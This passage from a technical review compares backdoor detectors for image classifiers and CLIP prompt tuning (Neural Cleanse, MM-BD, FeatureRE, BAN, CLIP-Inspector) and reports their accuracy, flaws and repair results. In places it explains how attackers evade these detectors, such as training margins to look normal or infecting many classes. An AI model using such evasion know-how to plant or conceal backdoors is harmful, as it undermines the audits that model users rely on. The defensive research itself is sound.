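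The last column shows whether the detector picked out the right class, which Tian and colleagues tested by comparing the index of the true target class with the highest index in each clean model. None of the results exceeded 0.40, even for GTSRB with ResNet-18, where the AUROC for detecting any backdoor reached 1.00. In that case Neural Cleanse flagged the models as suspicious, but mostly because of the wrong class. If a paper reported only whether the model's index exceeded a threshold, readers would count this as a success.

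However, the last column compares the target class with the most suspicious of ten clean classes on CIFAR-10 and of 43 on GTSRB. If the target looked just like a clean class, the expected value would therefore be about 0.09 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on GTSRB, not 0.5. The averages in the experiment were 0.17 and 0.09, so the target classes may have been slightly more suspicious than clean ones, although the samples are too small to be sure.

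The results for MobileNet on GTSRB show why clean models should be trained the same way as the backdoored models they are compared with, apart from the backdoor. The AUROC was between 0 and 0.38, so the backdoored models usually had lower anomaly indices than the clean ones. Tian and colleagues suspected that training a model for later compression lowers its index, with or without a backdoor. They compared clean models trained this way with normal clean models, and the AUROC was again extremely low. The original comparison had therefore mixed the effect of the backdoor with the effect of preparing the model for compression.

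Neural Cleanse can usually recognise the backdoor once pruning has activated it. In the full-size models, the trigger had little effect on the predictions. When Tian and colleagues ran the detector on pruned CIFAR-10 models, the AUROC was between 0.78 and 1.00 in five of six cases, and almost every detection identified the correct class. In the sixth case, a group of VGG-16 models, the AUROC was 0.18.

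They did not run Neural Cleanse on the quantised models because the search receives no useful gradients there. This supports the simpler explanation for the identical mask norms that Pandey and Ye found in their INT8 models. Pandey and Ye's advice to test a model before compressing it is also risky, since that test would miss a backdoor that only compression activates. Tian and colleagues recommend testing the model in the form in which people will use it. For a quantised model, it is safest to test both versions, using a detector that does not need gradients on the compressed one.

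### What the convention is good for

The usual stealth test takes little compute for small networks, and its code has been public since 2018. Many papers also use the same data sets and threshold, so readers can compare attacks at least roughly.

A low anomaly score, or pass, is also good evidence that a model doesn't contain the crudest kind of backdoor, one that behaves like a plain patch. In Zhang and colleagues' audit of public CIFAR-10 models, 79% of clean models passed, compared with about 5% of BadNets models in Pang and colleagues' results, so a clean model is roughly 16 times as likely to pass as a BadNets model. It is only about three times as likely to pass as a model with the Latent Backdoor. These ratios combine models from different groups and would change with the network, but they show that the value of a pass depends on the kind of backdoor.

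A high anomaly index is often more useful than a low one for judging whether an attack is stealthy. If Neural Cleanse flags several models backdoored with a new attack, identifies the right target class each time and rarely flags matching clean models, the attack is not stealthy against Neural Cleanse. The researcher can then skip the slower tests.

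## Comparisons with detectors that use a different score

AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so comparing the AUROCs of several detectors on the same models helps show whether a detector fails because of its threshold or its score.

### Triggers that work without a backdoor

Ordinary image classifiers have universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that cause errors on most pictures even though nobody trained the network to respond to them. Neural Cleanse searches for much the same thing, so it can find an effective trigger for a class that has no backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) shows this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In its CIFAR-10 example, the pattern looked like an aeroplane, and the network classified the altered pictures as aeroplanes.

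Neural Cleanse can tolerate universal perturbations that act as triggers if they are much larger than the attacker's trigger, but it fails if one is about as small. It also fails if its trigger search for the infected class finds a universal perturbation instead of the real trigger. Lukas and Kerschbaum attribute many of the backdoors Neural Cleanse missed in their tests to the second problem, since it often recovered a generic pattern that barely resembled the attacker's. In both cases, the gap between the infected and clean classes shrinks, and changing the detection threshold cannot restore it.

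### Comparing the model with a repaired copy

Their remedy, calibrated trigger inversion, starts by making a repaired copy of the suspect model. The defender trains the copy on a small set of trusted pictures, keeping its weights close to the suspect model's but pushing its internal representation of the pictures away from that model's. The copy should lose the backdoor but, because the two networks are still very similar, keep most of the universal perturbations.

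For each class c, the search then looks for a trigger that minimises this sum:

ℓ(c, f(x′)) + ℓ(y, g(x′))

Here f is the suspect model, g is the repaired copy and y is the picture's correct class. The trigger has to make the suspect model classify pictures as class c while the copy still classifies them correctly. A universal perturbation usually fools both networks, so this requirement steers the search away from it.

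The published formula for the final score seems to contain a mistake. It subtracts the copy's accuracy on the same pictures from the trigger's success rate in the suspect model. A perfect backdoor trigger would then score 100% − 100% = 0, and a universal perturbation that fools both networks would score 100%. Subtracting the trigger's success rate in the copy instead would correctly give the backdoor trigger the higher score.

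Lukas and Kerschbaum tested the method on 18-layer networks, varying the number of poisoned images. The method had a higher AUROC than Neural Cleanse at every poisoning level for both BadNets and a clean-label version of it. The table gives its results for six attacks. The two "adaptive" attacks leave the correct label on some poisoned images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: AUROC | ImageNet: attack success | ImageNet: AUROC |
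|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 0.76 | 97% | 0.97 |
| Adaptive blend | 94% | 0.65 | 56% | 0.95 |
| Adaptive patch | 100% | 0.73 | 75% | 1.00 |
| Label-consistent | 98% | 0.68 | 46% | 0.55 |
| Reflection | 38% | 0.70 | 74% | 1.00 |
| WaNet | 29% | 0.65 | 20% | 0.63 |

The CIFAR-10 figures improve on a poor baseline, but a buyer could not rely on them. They are much lower than the 0.976 that Guo and colleagues measured for Neural Cleanse on BadNets models. This may be because Lukas and Kerschbaum poisoned 50 of the 50,000 training images in their BadNets models, or 0.1%, compared with around 10% in the AEVA experiments. The ImageNet results look better, but Lukas and Kerschbaum trained only three models per setting.

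### The largest margin for each class

MM-BD does not search for a trigger at all. It starts from 30 images of random noise and adjusts each one to make this difference as large as possible:

g_c(x) − the largest g_k(x) among all other classes k

g_c(x) is the network's raw score for class c, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The best result is the maximum margin of class c. The method needs no clean pictures.

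Wang and colleagues argue that the target class has an unusually large margin because the trigger looks the same in every poisoned picture, while natural features vary, as they do from one bird to another. The network therefore overfits to the trigger, which raises the target class's score and lowers the other classes' scores.

They illustrate this with a linear model that classifies every training picture correctly by a margin of at least τ. For a clean picture of source class s, the score for s must exceed the score for the target t by at least τ. When the trigger is added, the score for t must exceed the score for s by at least τ. The trigger must therefore shift the difference between the two scores by at least 2τ. This shows that the trigger has a strong effect, but it doesn't limit how large the margins of the clean classes can be, so whether the target stands out has to be tested empirically.

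Wang and colleagues trained 30 clean CIFAR-10 models and 30 backdoored models for each of ten attacks. Each attack paired one of five triggers with either one or nine source classes. They counted a detection only if the detector identified the correct target class.

| CIFAR-10 models | Neural Cleanse | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque patches: detected | 89% | 92% |
| Chess board: detected | 83% | 88% |
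| One slightly altered pixel: detected | 47% | 92% |
| Blended patch: detected | 35% | 93% |
| Clean models: wrongly flagged | 43% | 13% |

Wang and colleagues report choosing the thresholds that gave the rival detectors their best performance, so a bad threshold probably doesn't explain Neural Cleanse's results. They gave it only ten clean images per class, far fewer than its developers used, which may explain some of the false alarms. But with the same images, Neural Cleanse detected opaque patches almost as well as MM-BD did. Its poor results on blended patches therefore suggest a problem with the mask norm, which is a bad measure of a trigger that only partly replaces each pixel.

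MM-BD was also faster than Neural Cleanse. It took 27 seconds per CIFAR-10 model instead of 308, and about eight minutes per TinyImageNet model instead of three hours.

MM-BD wrongly flagged four of 30 clean models at a threshold of p = 0.05, where one or two would be expected. Wang and colleagues attribute the excess to fitting a distribution to only nine scores. A stricter threshold of 0.005 removed the false alarms but reduced the detection rate from 91% to 82%. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which provide more scores, MM-BD flagged no clean models.

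A class can also have a large margin without a backdoor. MM-BD wrongly reported a backdoor in a clean network that Wang and colleagues had trained on far more pictures of trucks than of any other class. It also missed weak backdoors. Of ten models backdoored with a clean-label attack, it detected one when the attack succeeded 11% of the time and all ten when it succeeded 94% of the time.

An attacker who knows how MM-BD works and controls the training can make the margins look normal. In one model trained this way, the attack still succeeded 96% of the time, and the p-value was 0.34. A single pass through the data took nearly 11 hours, compared with 35 minutes for all of ordinary training. The target class in the Checkerboard attack had an unremarkable margin, which suggests that some attacks can evade MM-BD without this slower training.

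### Searching in feature space

Triggers that warp the picture do not fit Neural Cleanse's equation. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, therefore move the search from pixels to features, the values that a network computes from a picture in its inner layers. Their method, FeatureRE, splits the network after its last convolutional layer and applies the same kind of equation to the features a:

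a′ = (1 − m)·a + m·t

The mask m now selects features instead of pixels, and t holds the values that replace them. This relies on the observation that, in six attacks on CIFAR-10, pictures with the trigger produced similar values in a small group of neurons whatever else the pictures showed, even when the trigger looked different in each one.

A large enough feature mask could send any picture to any class, as a full-size pixel mask can. FeatureRE prevents this by training a second network to alter real pictures and taking t from the features of the altered pictures. It limits how much the pictures may change, how much the selected features may vary and how large the mask may be. If the recovered trigger sends more than 80% of the pictures to a class, FeatureRE reports a backdoor. The result depends on how well these limits are set, but not on the other classes' scores.

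Wang and colleagues report an average detection accuracy of 93% for FeatureRE. For the WaNet attack, they tested ten infected and ten clean models on each of MNIST and GTSRB, and FeatureRE classified 18 of the 20 correctly on each data set. That comparison omits Neural Cleanse but includes TABOR, a close relative. TABOR classified 11 models correctly on MNIST and 10 on GTSRB, about as well as guessing, and found only five of the 20 backdoors across both data sets. These results fit the view that pixel masks are the wrong thing to measure when the trigger warps the picture, though the samples are small.

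### Disturbing the weights

BAN disturbs the network instead of the picture. It multiplies the weights of every neuron by factors close to 1, chosen to cause the most errors on clean pictures. These errors spread over many classes in a clean network, but in a backdoored one many of them fall into the target class, because the disturbance activates the same neurons as the trigger.

Xu, Liu and colleagues found in *BAN* that the result varied a lot between runs, so they added a second step. A mask identifies the features the network needs for correct answers, and BAN removes them while the weights are still disturbed. This reduced accuracy sharply in backdoored models and hardly at all in clean ones. BAN reports a backdoor if a large share of the predictions falls into one class.

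The idea of separating features comes from an earlier detector, BTI-DBF. Xu and colleagues found that BTI-DBF does not penalise the size of its mask, so the mask can grow to include every feature, leaving none outside it, where the backdoor features should be. As a result, BTI-DBF, which was built for sophisticated triggers, could miss the oldest and simplest one, BadNets, whose features differ less from ordinary features than those of later attacks do. Penalising the mask's size corrected the problem.

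On average, BAN's detection rate was 9.99 percentage points higher than BTI-DBF's, and BAN ran 1.37 times as fast on CIFAR-10 and 5.11 times as fast on a set of 200 ImageNet classes. This is not a gain over Neural Cleanse. Some of the gain probably comes from the flaw in BTI-DBF, because Xu and colleagues give their corrected version a separate name, which suggests that they compared BAN with the uncorrected one. Like Neural Cleanse, BAN fails on the clean-label Narcissus backdoors.

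### A class-wise test for image-text models

An image-text model such as CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with the class names. Prompt tuning adapts such a model by training only a small extra network, leaving the large image and text networks unchanged. The extra network adds context to the class names based on each picture. If it contains a backdoor, the trigger barely changes the model's representation of the picture but shifts its representation of the text so that the target class matches best.

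*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tests for such backdoors with 1,000 unlabelled pictures that need not belong to any of the classes. For each of up to 50 classes, the detector looks for one pattern that makes the model prefer that class on all the pictures. The pattern can cover the whole picture but may change each pixel by at most 4 of the 255 brightness levels.

For each class, the detector records how often the pattern succeeds on other pictures and the average loss during the search, which is low if the class was easy to reach. It converts both figures to standard deviations from the average across classes, then subtracts the loss figure from the success figure. It standardises the results again and flags the model if any class scores 2 or higher.

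The next table shows the two ingredients for models trained on Caltech101, a set of object photographs. BadCLIP is an attack designed for prompt tuning, and SIBA faintly alters a small share of the pixels. The lead is the target's success rate minus the highest rate among the other classes.

| Model | Success rate for target | Lead over other classes | Average loss for target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7.5% | -26.4 points | 5.2 |
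| BadCLIP | 94.7% | 66.3 points | -8.2 |
| Blended | 99.0% | 72.7 points | -11.2 |
| SIBA | 92.7% | 65.8 points | -6.3 |
| WaNet | 73.3% | 50.6 points | -4.6 |

In the backdoored models, the target's loss was also 12 to 21 units below the highest loss among the other classes, compared with 2 units in the clean model. This gap is weaker evidence than the target's lead in success rate because it compares the target with the class that had the highest loss rather than the class closest to it.

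Neural Cleanse found triggers for the target class that worked more than 99% of the time in every model, clean or backdoored, but the trigger for at least one other class always worked slightly more often. The mask norms were more informative. The target's norm was between 575 and 4,896 in the backdoored models and 9,875 in the clean one, though a buyer would need the clean model to notice the difference.

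Jindal and colleagues tested ten clean models and 40 backdoored ones across ten data sets. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 correctly, with an AUROC of 0.973. Neural Cleanse had an AUROC of 0.495, which is no better than chance. CLIP-Inspector identified the right target in 37 of the 40 backdoored models and flagged three clean classes, while Neural Cleanse identified the right target in four and flagged 140 clean classes.

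The comparison is one-sided because none of the four attacks used an opaque patch, the kind of trigger that suits Neural Cleanse best. CLIP-Inspector also raised surprisingly few false alarms. If the scores of 50 clean classes were normally distributed, about 68% of clean models would have at least one class scoring above 2, but CLIP-Inspector wrongly flagged only one of ten. In a further test, Jindal and colleagues discarded a high score because the recovered pattern succeeded less than half the time. If they applied this rule throughout, it would explain the low number of false alarms, but their published algorithm does not include it.

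In that further test, the attacker trained the models to ignore near copies of the trigger. CLIP-Inspector still detected eight of the ten backdoors, and the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 64%.

### Which detectors still need clean classes

A new score does not remove the weakness to many infected classes if the detector still decides by comparing classes with each other.

| Detector | What it scores | When it reports a backdoor | Needs mostly clean classes |
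|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Mask norm | One class is an outlier | Yes |
| MM-BD | Maximum margin | One class is an outlier | Yes |
| CLIP-Inspector | Success rate and loss | One class is an outlier | Yes |
| Calibrated trigger inversion | Difference from a repaired copy | Highest score exceeds a limit | No |
| FeatureRE | Success rate of a feature trigger | Success rate exceeds 80% | No |
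| BAN | Predictions under disturbed weights | Many fall into one class | No |

If each class has its own trigger, BAN's errors are no longer concentrated in a single class. For this case, Xu and colleagues propose checking the predictions for each class separately.

CLIP-Inspector is more vulnerable than Neural Cleanse to multiple infected classes because it uses the mean and standard deviation, which infected classes distort more easily than the median and MAD. If k of n classes are infected and share the same high score, and the rest share the same low one, the infected classes lie √((n − k)/k) standard deviations above the mean. This figure drops to 2 when a fifth of the classes are infected, and variation among the clean classes lowers it further. Jindal and colleagues tested only models with a single target, so they did not measure how many infected classes it takes to make the detector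 fail in practice.

An experiment in MM-BD shows that the outlier test can fail even when the score still works. Wang and colleagues built ten CIFAR-10 models in which every class was a target. The outlier test compares classes within a model, so it cannot work on these models. Their margins, however, hardly overlapped with those of ten clean models. For false-alarm rates below 25%, the area under the ROC curve was 0.247 out of a possible 0.25.

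The same happened to Neural Cleanse on traffic-sign models with many infected classes. A fixed limit taken from clean models would help in these cases, but not with blended patches or prompt-tuned models, where the mask norm itself is the problem.

### Other triggers for the same backdoor

The difference between a recovered trigger and the attacker's matters when a user repairs the model with the recovered one. Lukas and Kerschbaum retrained backdoored models with the triggers that Neural Cleanse recovered, using 1% of the clean training data. On CIFAR-10, the attacker's BadNets trigger then succeeded 13% of the time, but the label-consistent trigger still succeeded 95% of the time. On ImageNet, the BadNets trigger succeeded 83% of the time after retraining.

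Jindal and colleagues had more success. Retraining with the pattern from CLIP-Inspector reduced the average success rate of the real triggers from 84% to 6%. A random pattern reduced it only to 53%, and a pattern recovered for the wrong class reduced it only to 47%. The pattern recovered for the correct class must therefore have had something in common with the real trigger, even if it looked different.

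However, a repair that stops the real trigger may leave the backdoor reachable in other ways. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, measured how the real trigger shifts a network's features on average. They then searched for other small changes to each picture that led to the target class through a similar shift. They tried this on CIFAR-10 models repaired with either BAN's method or neural attention distillation (NAD). The table shows how often the pictures ended up in the target class.

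| Attack | After BAN: real trigger | After BAN: other changes | After NAD: real trigger | After NAD: other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blended | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Input-aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Abad and colleagues conclude that the repairs break the link between one trigger and the target class but leave the backdoor in the network's features. The experiment does not fully establish this, because the search tailors each change to a single picture, and such changes can fool networks that never had a backdoor. A standard attack that ignores the feature shift did about as well on an unrepaired BadNets model (99.9% versus 99.8%). Abad and colleagues checked that the original triggers do nothing in clean models, but they give no success rates for tailored changes there, so it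 is unclear how much of the 63% to 87% comes from the backdoor. A single pattern that worked on many pictures would be stronger evidence, but they leave the search for one to future work.

Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a recovered trigger is the attacker's. It could instead be another pattern that activates the same backdoor, or a universal perturbation unrelated to any attack, and its appearance and success rate alone are not enough to tell which. A user who has repaired a model should also search it for triggers again from scratch, since a low success rate for the old trigger shows only that this pattern no longer works.
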